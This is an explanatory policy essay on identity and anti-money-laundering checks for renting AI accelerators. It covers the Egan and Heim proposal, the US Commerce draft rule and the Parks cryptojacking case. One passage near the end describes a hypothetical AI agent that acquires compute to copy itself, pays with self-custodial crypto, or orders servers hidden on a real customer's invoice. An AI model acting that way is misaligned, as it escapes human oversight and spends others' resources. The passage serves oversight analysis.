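# Customer identity and anti-money-laundering checks as barriers to illicit AI compute

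## How accelerators are rented and where identity is checked

An AI accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Training a large model can take thousands of accelerators running for weeks, and running a finished model for many users also takes a fair number. Most organisations cannot afford that much hardware, so they rent it over the internet from a cloud provider, a business that owns data centres and sells time on the machines inside. Under this arrangement, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets servers, storage and networking, and the provider looks after the building, power and chips. An accelerator instance is a rented server with one or more accelerators attached.

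Renting normally means opening an account and paying. Both steps leave some record of the customer, so they are natural places to try to stop people who should not have the chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to check customers' identities as banks do. They noted that a government cannot recall a chip once it has left the country, while a provider can cut off access to a rented one at any time. But this only helps if the provider knows who the customer is, and in an ordinary rental it may know little.

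### From sign-up to invoice

Suppose a small company wants to rent a server for a month with eight H100s, a data-centre accelerator that Nvidia released in 2022. The company goes to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. AWS asks for an email address, a password, contact details, a payment method and a billing address, then sends a code to a phone number. Accounts based in India may need additional verification. Account activation typically takes minutes but can take up to a day.

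The customer also picks a personal or business account. AWS says the two work identically and differ only in the billing information it requests. The phone code shows that the person signing up can answer that phone, but the standard steps don't require a passport, proof that the company exists, or its owner's name.

The provider learns more from the card. AWS places a small hold on it, and the billing address must match the one the customer's bank has on file. In effect, the provider relies on the bank's identity check. A match shows that someone has the card details and knows the billing address, which is good evidence of an honest customer's identity but weaker evidence if the details were stolen. At this point AWS can decline the card, ask for documents or refuse the account.

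The provider then sets a quota, which limits how many accelerators an account may rent. New accounts at the large clouds usually start with a small allowance for the most powerful instances, or none, and customers who want more must submit a request with the server type, number and region, and sometimes a few lines about the work. Software can approve small requests, while staff are more likely to review large ones. Providers use quotas to ration scarce machines and limit losses from unpaid bills, so reviewers mostly want to know whether the account will pay. Still, this may be the only time in a small rental when a person at the provider reads anything about the customer's work, and the provider would lose only the sale by refusing.

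AWS also sells reservations, called Capacity Blocks, for customers who need a set number of accelerators on set dates. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, the customer pays the reservation fee up front. Prepayment removes most of the risk of an unpaid bill, and presumably also reduces the provider's commercial incentive to vet the customer closely.

Once the server is running, the provider knows how many accelerators the customer has, for how long, and how they are networked. It can see the IP addresses that connect and roughly how much data goes in and out, but normally not what the customer is computing. Egan and Heim write that a provider can collect statements of purpose but will struggle to verify them, since training a model and running one both use a lot of compute. Some providers sell "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for them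 to look at a customer's data. Egan and Heim think the type of cluster, its networking and the chip-hours still give a useful hint about the work, without anyone reading private code. That seems right for a large training run but is less convincing for eight accelerators, because a startup running a customer-service model and a gang running a model that writes scam messages could produce much the same usage record.

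The person who signed up may not be the one giving the commands, either. AWS explains in the documentation for its China regions how customers can have an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) manage their cloud resources. One sign-in can last up to 12 hours without anybody stepping in.

The invoice comes last and carries the account name, which AWS (2025) lets the customer choose. A customer without a reservation usually pays after using the compute, often monthly, so the provider is extending credit. If the card was stolen, the real cardholder's complaint may arrive after the computation has finished. The provider can then suspend the account and give its records to the police, but it cannot take back the computation.

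### What banks check, and who else has to

Businesses use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, who owns it and why it wants the service. Broader anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require financial firms to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. In the US, these rules come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces them.

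Suppose the same small company opens a bank account. The bank first identifies the company by collecting a name, an address and a tax number, then verifies those details against documents or official registers. Signing up for a cloud service involves plenty of identification but little verification.

The bank also has to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. If the company belongs to a second company, which belongs to a man in another country, the bank has to identify the man. FinCEN's definition, as Egan and Heim quote it, covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25 percent of it. Shell companies, which exist on paper and do little or no business, make beneficial owners hard to find. From January 2024, a FinCEN rule required companies registered in the US to report their owners, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted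 companies formed in the US, so there is no complete federal list of those companies' owners.

Next, the bank screens for sanctions by comparing the names it has found with government lists of people and companies it may not deal with. It then monitors the account for activity that does not fit the customer, such as a bakery that starts receiving large transfers from six countries. It examines riskier customers more closely. When something seems wrong, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN and is not allowed to tell the customer about it. The report gives investigators a lead but does not by itself stop a payment.

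Egan and Heim describe mixed results from these checks in banking. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid them. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their money into smaller amounts. This practice, known as structuring, is now itself a crime. The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide.

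Cryptocurrency exchanges, which convert cryptocurrency to and from ordinary money or other cryptocurrencies, have similar legal duties. US rules treat an exchange with US customers as a money transmitter. It must register with FinCEN, run an AML programme, file suspicious-activity reports and pass on the names of the sender and recipient with larger transfers (the "travel rule"). The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets AML standards, has extended its recommendations to exchanges. These recommendations take effect only through each country's laws, and countries differ a lot in how seriously they enforce them.

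Cloud providers are in a different position because they are not financial firms. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that US providers were not obliged to verify a customer's identity before selling access to advanced AI compute. The US Commerce Department has since proposed requiring them to do so. Providers do most of their current checks voluntarily, to avoid fraud and bad debts.

US sanctions law forbids all American companies to deal with people on the Treasury's sanctions list, or with companies at least half owned by people on it. A US cloud provider therefore may not serve a sanctioned customer, but the law does not specify how the provider must identify its customers. Comparing account names with the list will catch a sanctioned firm that signs up under its own name, but catching one that uses a shell company requires checking who owns the customer, which banks must do and cloud providers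 mostly do not have to.

### The exchange and the cloud account

A person with illicit money faces two main checkpoints before renting an accelerator. One is the exchange, which links cryptocurrency to named accounts, and the other is the cloud account used to buy compute.

A thief who holds bitcoin and wants to rent a server from a large cloud provider will typically have to sell the bitcoin at an exchange, move the proceeds into a bank account and pay by card. The exchange, the bank and the cloud provider each end up with a record of the customer. Some GPU marketplaces take cryptocurrency directly, so the buyer doesn't need a bank or a card. The buyer may not need an exchange either if they already have coins in a self-custodial wallet, which is controlled by whoever holds its key rather than by a company.

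Each checkpoint has only some of the relevant information. An exchange may know who its customer is but not that a withdrawal will pay for accelerators. The cloud provider knows about the accelerators but seldom knows where the money came from. Egan and Heim suggest that providers treat an unclear source of funding as a warning sign in very large compute purchases, and that the customer might have to explain it or lose access. The provider could then consider some of what the exchange knows when making its decision. Nobody is proposing checks this thorough for small purchases.

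Bitcoin and most other large cryptocurrencies are only partly anonymous. Anyone can download the blockchain, a shared record of every transfer. Each entry gives the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time, but no names. An address is a string of characters that software derives from a secret key, and anyone can make a new one in a moment without registering it.

The blockchain doesn't record names, so investigators have to get them elsewhere. Suppose a marketplace receives a payment from address C, and the blockchain shows that C got the coins from B, which got them from A, an address belonging to an exchange. Investigators can then use a legal order to ask the exchange which customer withdrew that amount at that time. They can also group addresses, because when a single transfer spends coins from several addresses, the same person probably holds the keys to all of them.

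Tracing cryptocurrency payments to a person can fail. Some services pool many users' coins to obscure where they came from, and a few currencies hide addresses and amounts by design. Investigators may also reach an exchange that never collected real names or won't answer their requests. The payment record is permanent, though, so a name discovered years later can still be linked to old payments. This helps in prosecuting someone but is much less useful for stopping a rental, because the month of compute is usually over by the time anyone has traced the coins to a person.

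### What a month of compute costs

At an assumed round price of $2.50 per hour for each H100, renting one eight-accelerator server for a 30-day month (720 hours) costs 8 × 720 × $2.50 = $14,400. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators, or 125 such servers, costs $1.8 million per month.

The round price is now a little low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. For shorter rentals, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a mid-October price of $2.74 in completed deals at smaller, AI-focused providers, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) listed the H100 at $2.95 and the newer B200 at $9.52 by late November.

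List prices at particular providers run higher. Lambda, an AI-focused cloud, charges $3.99 per accelerator-hour for a single eight-H100 server and $5.54 in a cluster of 256, according to its *AI cloud pricing*. AWS listed H100 reservations in US regions at $5.19 before a price revision due in October 2026. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) gave the rate as $5.97 in an October 2026 update.

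| Price used | Per H100-hour | 8 for a month | 1,000 for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $2.50 | $14,400 | $1.80 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $15,782 | $1.97 million |
| Market reading, late November 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $16,992 | $2.12 million |
| Lambda, single server / 256-accelerator cluster rate | $3.99 / $5.54 | $22,982 | $3.99 million |
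| AWS reservation, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $34,387 | $4.30 million |

Renting a single server at any of these prices looks ordinary, because startups and university groups routinely spend this much. Lambda rents out its eight-H100 server self-serve, "in minutes". An account that asks for one on its first day may run into a quota or a fraud check, especially if the card and the address don't match, but an account with a few months of paid bills probably won't.

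Renting a cluster of 1,000 H100s usually involves a contract, a credit check and several conversations. Lambda's price list shows "Talk to our team" instead of a self-service option for 16 or more accelerators. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024) gives a maximum of 64 servers, or 512 GPUs, per reservation, so under that limit 1,000 H100s would need more than one booking. SemiAnalysis described on-demand capacity as sold out across all GPU types in early 2026. Scarcity adds to the scrutiny, because a provider with more buyers than chips can be selective. But the provider's staff in these conversations are generally there to make a sale, and the credit check establishes that the buyer can pay $2 million, so a front company with a rich parent will pass it easily.

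It is also worth seeing how far even this cluster falls below the level at which Egan and Heim wanted mandatory checks to begin. They suggested starting at roughly the amount of computation that went into training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and training runs commonly get around 40 percent of that in practice. A thousand of them over a month (2.6 million seconds) therefore do

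0.4 × 10^15 × 1,000 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^24 operations.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 operations, so the cluster would need about 20 months to reach the threshold. The eight-accelerator server would need more than 200 years.

Egan and Heim deliberately set a high threshold so that their scheme covers only the most powerful models. They acknowledge that it would miss smaller models that could still help with biochemical weapons or cyberattacks, which they leave to other safeguards. They also want the government to revise the threshold regularly, because better algorithms get the same result from less computation. As with the banks' $10,000 rule, a customer can evade a fixed threshold by splitting a project into pieces that each stay below it. Egan and Heim expect providers to spot one customer posing as several, but spotting one who spreads the work over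 different providers would require those companies to share information, which US antitrust law may restrict.

### Who the checks are meant to stop

Criminals mostly want compute that is free or that nobody can trace to them. Someone who uses a stolen card or breaks into another customer's account is taking money from the provider or its customers, so the provider has every reason to stop them, and the card hold, the phone code and the quota all help. A criminal who pays in full and only wants to stay anonymous is harder to stop, because they look like a good customer to the provider and $14,400 is not much for a profitable fraud gang. Catching them depends more on the payment trail, or on a victim who complains about what the server is doing.

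By contrast, companies that sanctions or export controls bar from the chips have real revenue and staff. To train competitive models, they need hundreds or thousands of accelerators for months. They can hardly hide use on that scale from the provider, but they can hide who they are. A barred company may appear as a properly registered firm in a third country, or it may go through a reseller, which rents capacity from a provider and rents it on to its own customers. Checking the passport of such a firm's director would not expose the barred company, because the passport would be real. The checks that matter are those on beneficial ownership and on who will actually use the machines, and Egan and Heim's proposed list includes both.

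What is barred has also changed. In 2023 Egan and Heim described a gap in US export controls, which covered shipping a chip but not renting time on one, so Chinese organisations could use controlled chips through the cloud. They argued against closing the gap with a blanket ban because they thought a handful of rented chips would not change China's capabilities, and a ban could push Chinese customers towards building up their own suppliers. The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad addresses the same gap.

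The newest concern is AI agents acting without a responsible person, which Egan and Heim discuss only in a footnote. They describe a model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more compute, for instance to copy itself, and they say checks should ensure that whoever obtains compute is a legitimate legal entity. An ordinary cloud sign-up is a poor test of this because it requires an email address, a phone number and a card, all of which software can use if it obtains them. A bank's check is harder for an agent to pass because it relies on documents that a government issued to a particular person or company, but cryptocurrency in a self-custodial wallet can be used to pay without a bank. The hardest case is an agent working inside a real customer's account. The customer passed the checks at sign-up, perhaps years ago, and any server the agent orders on its own initiative appears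 on the same invoice as the customer's other purchases.

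## The proposed US identity rule for cloud customers

Two plans from 2023 and 2024 would have made US cloud providers find out who rents their accelerators. Egan and Heim wanted thorough checks on a handful of very large customers. The US Commerce Department proposed lighter checks on every foreign customer, even one renting a single small server. The Commerce plan appears never to have become law, but the arguments raised during its public comment period apply to almost any identity rule for compute.

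### Thorough checks on a few customers

Egan and Heim start from the computation used to build a leading model, which had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010. Most developers rent their chips, so a government that wants to know who is building the most powerful models can ask the few companies, most of them American, that have enough chips to rent out. These companies bill by the chip-hour, which converts easily into a number of operations, so they can identify a very large project from its bill.

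Under the scheme, the government would set a compute threshold and keep revising it, tell providers what to collect and report, build a unit inside the Commerce Department to run it all, and persuade other countries to adopt something similar. Egan and Heim expect enforcement to be hard, since providers understand their own systems far better than a new regulator would. They suggest spot checks on customers, cash rewards for employees who report violations, and fines big enough to prevent a repeat of the bank rules' early years, when hardly anyone complied.

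Above the threshold, a provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also need the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers of senior staff and beneficial owners. It would check these details against official registers, ask what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer was renting it to.

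The checks would continue after sign-up. If a customer said it would run a finished model but its usage looked more like training, the provider would have to reassess the customer. Providers would report customers that matched a government description of a high-risk customer, such as a company whose directors had close ties to a country of concern, or one that sent large amounts of data there. They would also keep records of the customers they refused, which could help if the same people tried another provider.

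Egan and Heim want warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and a cut-off at the threshold if the checks are incomplete. They expect few borderline cases because so few companies train frontier models that most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and a customer with that budget can cover the cost of some paperwork.

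That makes the scheme cheap, but it also means nobody renting the $14,400 server from the previous section gets checked. Egan and Heim suggest a second tier to deal with this. A 2021 presidential order already directed Commerce to write identity rules for all cloud services, so the government could apply light checks to everyone and reserve thorough ones for the largest projects.

### Lighter checks on every foreign customer

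President Trump signed that order, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. It was a response to foreign hackers who rented US servers, attacked US targets from them and moved to new servers before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers that kept no record of who their customers were. In October 2023, President Biden added AI in Executive Order 14110. He directed Commerce to require providers both to report foreign customers training certain large models and to ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities.

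The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is the draft rule Commerce published to carry out both orders. It would cover any US person or company that offers or resells IaaS, even as a free trial. The test for IaaS is whether customers can run software of their own choosing, as they can on a rented accelerator server. A US provider's foreign subsidiary would not count as a US provider.

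Suppose a startup in Lisbon wants to rent the eight-H100 server from a US cloud. The provider would have to collect:

- its name, business address, country of incorporation and the place it will use the server from
- an email address and a phone number
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet address
- the IP addresses that people use to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each visit
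- the names of its beneficial owners, and the same details for each of them

Commerce thought many providers already held most of this information, so verification would be the bigger change. Each provider would write its own customer identification programme, which could verify identity through documents, other methods or both, as long as the provider formed "a reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The programme would also have to cover failed checks, including when to refuse, restrict or close an account. Providers would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

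The wallet address would help with a problem from the previous section, that the exchange knows who the customer is while the cloud provider knows about the accelerators. Investigators who traced an attack to a rented server could get the wallet address from the provider and follow the coins back to an exchange, which might have the customer's name. They could do this only after the attack, because the provider would have to record the address but not investigate where the coins came from.

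Beneficial owners, whom Commerce defined in the same way as FinCEN, matter more for companies that export controls bar from getting the chips. A front company's papers can all be genuine, so the question about ownership is the first one it is likely to struggle to answer. But the provider mostly has to take the customer's answer and then look for evidence, because there is no complete federal list of owners to check it against. A provider that concluded the customer and all its owners were "US persons" could end its checks there. Any company formed under US law counts as a US person, so a US-registered firm that hid its foreign owner could escape the rule entirely.

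Foreign resellers would need their own identification programmes, for which the US provider would be responsible. The provider would have to certify each reseller's programme to Commerce every year and provide a copy within ten days of a request. If it knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a person who wilfully broke the rule could go to prison for up to 20 years.

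### Training reports and special measures

The identity checks had no compute threshold, but a separate part of the draft applied only to large models. It required a provider to report to Commerce within 15 days when it knew that a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by deliberately not asking. In one of Commerce's examples, a US company invests in a foreign AI firm, pays partly in cloud credits, and has to report if it has reason to believe the firm will use the credits to train such a model.

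The report to Commerce would identify the customer and give the training run's estimated number of operations, start and end dates, and type of accelerator. It would also describe how the customer protects the trained model from theft and list relevant security incidents from the previous four years. The customer would not need permission to train. Commerce could ask more questions about the project but would need a separate legal power to stop it.

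The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting companies, data centres and similar firms, objected that providers cannot see what their customers compute and would have to rely on what customers told them. This is partly right, but a provider can see when an order is for thousands of closely connected accelerators for months, and few activities other than training a large model need that. The provider could reasonably ask questions about such an order, though it could not tell whether the model would be good at hacking.

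Commerce could also impose "special measures" that ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person who used US servers for attacks, or for people in a country where many did. Each measure would last up to a year unless Commerce renewed it, and providers would get at least 180 days before they had to act. That delay is very slow against hackers who change servers in days. The measures make more sense against a foreign reseller that serves hackers year after year, because a reseller has a business to lose.

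### The exemption for deterring abuse

A provider could avoid the identity programme if Commerce approved its "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". This would be a written system for spotting and responding to signs of misuse, which Commerce calls red flags. A red flag could be strange account activity, suspicious identity details or a warning from a victim. The provider might then watch the account more closely, contact the customer, shut the account down or call the police. Senior management would have to approve the deterrence programme, and staff would have to keep it up to date.

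When deciding whether to exempt a provider, Commerce would also consider whether it voluntarily helped investigators and whether it joined a group of providers that shared information about threats. Foreign resellers could also qualify for the exemption. An exempt provider would still have to report large training runs, and Commerce could withdraw the exemption at any time.

The reasoning behind this is sensible for hacking. A provider that notices an attack and stops it within an hour does more good than one that holds a copy of the attacker's passport, especially if the passport is forged or borrowed. In practice, providers vary a lot in how well they handle abuse.

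Monitoring for abuse works less well for AI compute. A server attacking a hospital sends out traffic that somebody will notice, but a server training a model or writing scam messages may look like any other busy machine. The Commerce Department says four large providers dominate the market. If they won exemptions, presumably with help from their security teams, the identity checks would not apply to much of the accelerator market, where monitoring reveals the least.

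Industry groups disliked the exemption for a different reason. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that applying could be more work than the identity checks themselves, with no timetable for a decision and no assurance that an exemption would last. It also pointed out that providers would have to treat suspicious identity details as a red flag, which seems to assume that they collect those details. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, wanted the arrangement reversed. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) called for a broad exemption for firms with good security and extra duties only for those that did too little. That would cost honest firms less, but Commerce would have to identify the bad providers first, and a provider can have good security without knowing who is renting its chips.

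### What became of the proposal

Public comment closed on April 29, 2024, and the rule seems to have gone no further. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025.

The proposed rule also lost part of its legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. That order contained the instruction behind the training reports and the one specifically about foreign resellers. Trump left in place that day his own 2021 order, which supports the basic identity checks, the special measures and the exemption, so Commerce could finish the identity rule without the AI parts. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad is a separate export-control measure.

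### What happens to a compute threshold

Commerce never gave a number for the training reports. It planned to publish technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. Biden's order did contain a temporary definition, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At the H100 speed used in the previous section, a cluster like that has about 100,000 accelerators. At 40 percent of full speed, the training itself would take

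10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million accelerator-hours.

Reaching the threshold costs about $174 million at $2.50 an hour. A foreign company could spend $100 million on a single training run and stay well below it.

A foreign developer might build a leading model without triggering a report at the 10^26 threshold if better algorithms cut the compute needed far enough. In 2023 it was reasonable to expect that the best models would soon all exceed that threshold. Egan and Heim wrote that training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months, and they expected more developers to cross their own, lower threshold over time. But they also recognised that better algorithms could reduce the compute needed.

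Egan and Heim's threshold, at GPT-4's level of roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, does somewhat better, and they accepted that the government might have to lower it. But a lower threshold covers more companies, including some far from the frontier, which makes it harder to promise that only a few rich customers will face the paperwork. Their expectation that most customers would be far below the threshold would also be less convincing if leading models used fewer than 10^26 operations.

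The rule's reach depends on which compute the provider counts. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because developers experiment and start again. A model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train might therefore need between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10^26 in total. A rule with a 10^26 threshold would miss this model if it counted only the training run, but might catch it if it counted everything the customer rents. Providers already have each customer's total for billing, but a rule based on that total would also cover companies that train nothing and use a lot of compute to serve their own customers.

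ITIF argued that bad actors can stay just below any threshold, and that a fixed number is of little use while capabilities keep changing. Commerce wanted to update the number often through "interpretive rules", which agencies can issue without a new round of public comment. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that this would be illegal, because a number that decides who must report creates a new duty rather than explaining an existing one. If that is correct, each update needs a formal process that takes months, and the threshold may be out of date again by the end of it.

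None of this affects the basic identity checks, which would apply to the Lisbon startup whether it rented eight accelerators or 8,000.

### The objections

#### Cost to small providers

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost the whole industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million. It assumed between 25 and 1,837 affected companies, so even the highest estimate is less than $100,000 per company. Checking and recording one customer would take an employee 20 minutes on average.

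The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought this was far too low. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. The coalition also cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, and noted that more than 17,000 US firms work in hosting and data processing.

Commerce's partial answer was to let resellers adopt their supplier's programme and let small firms with simple services use simpler checks. It refused to exempt small firms altogether because attackers would then use them.

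The coalition's argument is persuasive for a company that hosts blogs for a few dollars a year. Commerce's definition was broad enough to worry such companies, and they could never recover the cost of a serious check. The argument is much weaker for accelerator rental. Even a $4,500 review, at the top of the banks' range, is less than a third of one month's rent for the eight-H100 server and 0.25% of the $1.8 million rent for 1,000 accelerators for a month. A rule limited to accelerators would avoid most of this objection, although a small GPU cloud would still have to pay the set-up cost.

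#### Privacy and stolen documents

ITIF warned that customers would have to submit scans of identity documents, and that hackers would then attack cloud providers to steal them. It also expected trouble with European privacy law, since regulators there were already suspicious of US government access to data held by US clouds. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition worried about people under repressive governments who depend on private services such as VPNs, which hide a user's IP address and encrypt their traffic. These people would count as foreign customers and might lose access if they couldn't prove who they were.

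The draft was milder than these comments suggest. Commerce left out national identity numbers and allowed checks that use no documents. A provider that checked a passport could keep a description instead of a copy. Providers would have to restrict access to the records, and what they sent Commerce about their identity programmes would mostly be descriptions and totals, though names would appear in the training reports. Even so, providers would hold names, home addresses, payment details and a log of every visit for at least two years after an account closed, and these records would be worth stealing even without passport scans. It would probably be safest for an outside service to check the document, tell the provider the result and delete the scan. Commerce asked for comments on privacy-protecting methods, but the draft did not require providers to use any.

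#### Checking only foreigners

Both groups objected that a provider cannot know which customers are foreign until it has checked them, and that dishonest foreigners will claim to be American if that lets them avoid the check. This objection is hard to answer. Bureau of Industry and Security staff evidently saw the problem, because their draft told providers to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person, and asked the public whether the required data would be enough to tell US customers from foreign ones.

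Verifying every customer would be the straightforward fix, but Commerce may not have had the authority to require it. Commerce was relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president act against foreign threats during a declared emergency. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the act gives no power over a sale between a US provider and a US customer. On that reading, Commerce could legally require checks only on customers who said they were foreign or whose payment details and IP addresses suggested they were. Congress could solve this by passing a law that covers all customers, as bank rules do, but every American who rents a server would then have to prove their identity.

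Doubts about the whole idea are also most convincing here. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security concluded in September 2023 that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. According to the coalition, the committee expected the checks to expand the market for fake and stolen identities, and it knew of no rigorous studies on how to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. Commerce admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on the rule's benefits.

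The case for the rule rested largely on helping investigations, since a verified name, a payment record and a list of IP addresses give the police somewhere to start. That benefit is real but more modest than keeping attackers out. The records are also more useful against a company that needs the same cluster for six months than against a hacker who needs a server for a few days.

#### Customers moving abroad

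ITIF expected honest foreign customers to choose non-US providers, both to avoid the checks and because they would suspect that the US government was watching. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition added that these customers might end up with providers that had weaker security or were closer to foreign governments. Egan and Heim accept that the US could lose business if it acted alone, so they want other countries to adopt the same checks. They think the US could eventually threaten to withhold chips from countries that refuse, but should try diplomacy first.

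India introduced a similar rule in April 2022, when its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud providers, virtual-server firms and VPN companies to keep validated names, addresses and contact details for their customers. They also had to record why each customer wanted the service, which IP addresses the customer received and who owned the customer, and keep all these records for at least five years after the customer left. The order covered both Indian and foreign customers, so providers did not have to tell them apart. CERT-In later said the order did not apply to VPNs that companies run for their own staff, and gave providers until September 2022 to start validating customers.

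Several VPN companies pulled their servers out of India before then, starting with ExpressVPN in June, followed by Surfshark and NordVPN. ExpressVPN kept selling connections with Indian IP addresses but ran them from machines in Singapore and the UK, and its customers noticed little difference. India did not get the records from these companies.

This supports the objection, but only for services like VPNs. A VPN company sells privacy, so a rule that makes it record its customers ruins the product. Its servers are also cheap and easy to replace in another country. The big cloud companies stayed in India under the same order, and in May 2023 AWS announced plans to invest another $12.7 billion there by 2030. Their customers mostly want reliable computing and already give their names to get an invoice.

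Accelerators are closer to the second case. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs a suitable building and a lot of power, so its owner can't quickly move it abroad. A customer can switch to a foreign provider more easily, but only if that provider has spare chips, and providers everywhere were short of them in early 2026. A customer who needs only eight accelerators has many more options. These might include the foreign subsidiary of a US cloud provider. Commerce left such subsidiaries outside its definition of a US provider, although the reseller rules would still apply if the subsidiary were renting out its parent's machines.

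## The Parks case: cloud accounts opened behind company names

The Commerce Department's draft rule covered foreign customers, so it would have done little to stop Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, who opened cloud accounts in the names of his own companies. Between January and August 2021, he took more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two providers without paying and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors called this "cryptojacking", which means mining with somebody else's machines or electricity without permission, although Parks had opened accounts rather than hacked into servers.

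### What the court record establishes

Two days after Parks's arrest on April 13, 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York announced charges of wire fraud (cheating someone out of money or property by electronic communication), money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions (*Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*, 2024). In December 2024 Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud alone, according to the office's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Case*.

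Judge Eric Komitee sentenced Parks in August 2025 to a year and a day in prison, out of a possible 20 years. The office's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* adds that he had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, and that the court would set the amount of restitution later.

All three announcements give the same two totals. DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* uses the indictment to break down the loss into $2.5 million at a company based in Seattle and more than $969,000 at one based in Redmond, Washington. These add up to slightly less than $3.5 million, presumably because of rounding. Reddick reported in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* that the indictment put the cryptocurrency at over $970,000. This figure is separate from the Redmond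 company's loss, though the two are almost the same.

Prosecutors never named the providers. DCD inferred that they were AWS and Microsoft, and the indictment's descriptions hardly fit anyone else.

Other details have weaker support. The company names, the raised service levels and the unpaid bills are fairly reliable, because prosecutors repeated them at the plea and again at sentencing. The number of accounts and the speed with which Parks replaced them come from press reports of the indictment, and his guilty plea to wire fraud doesn't mean he admitted everything in it. The laundering is also the prosecutors' allegation, since he did not plead guilty to that charge.

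### At the cloud providers

Parks registered accounts under various names, companies and email addresses, including addresses at the domains of MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. Toulas and Bitdefender describe the identities as fake, but the U.S. Attorney's Office says Parks operated both companies, and DCD found a LinkedIn profile that named him as the owner of MultiMillionaire. He may well have mixed real companies with invented names. A provider that looked up MultiMillionaire would probably have found a real business whose owner had more than 100,000 followers.

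A new account is of little use to a thief while its quota is low, so Parks asked for a higher one. SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million* reports that the higher service levels he obtained included GPUs. He told one provider that he was building a "global online training company" and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously", though neither the company nor the students existed.

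Parks's lie was plausible because a business with 10,000 simultaneous users would need a lot of servers, and the person reviewing the request had a commercial reason to hope it was true. But such a business would mostly send video to students, and its usage would drop at night, whereas mining keeps processors working around the clock. A reviewer who compared the story with the usage a week later might have noticed the difference. Egan and Heim wanted providers to make this kind of reassessment, but only for customers far larger than Parks.

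Parks also obtained deferred billing, which lets a customer pay later than usual. This helps an honest startup that is waiting for investors' money, but it is effectively a loan from the provider. Combining it with a high quota was more dangerous than granting either alone, because Parks could run up a large debt before anybody expected him to pay. With prompt billing, the first failed payment would have exposed the fraud, and a low quota would have kept the debt small.

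According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Parks "deflected" the providers' questions about odd data usage and growing unpaid balances. SecurityWeek says he did not respond to them, but the prosecutors' word suggests that he gave answers that delayed the providers. Each day of delay made him money because the machines kept mining while staff waited for an explanation.

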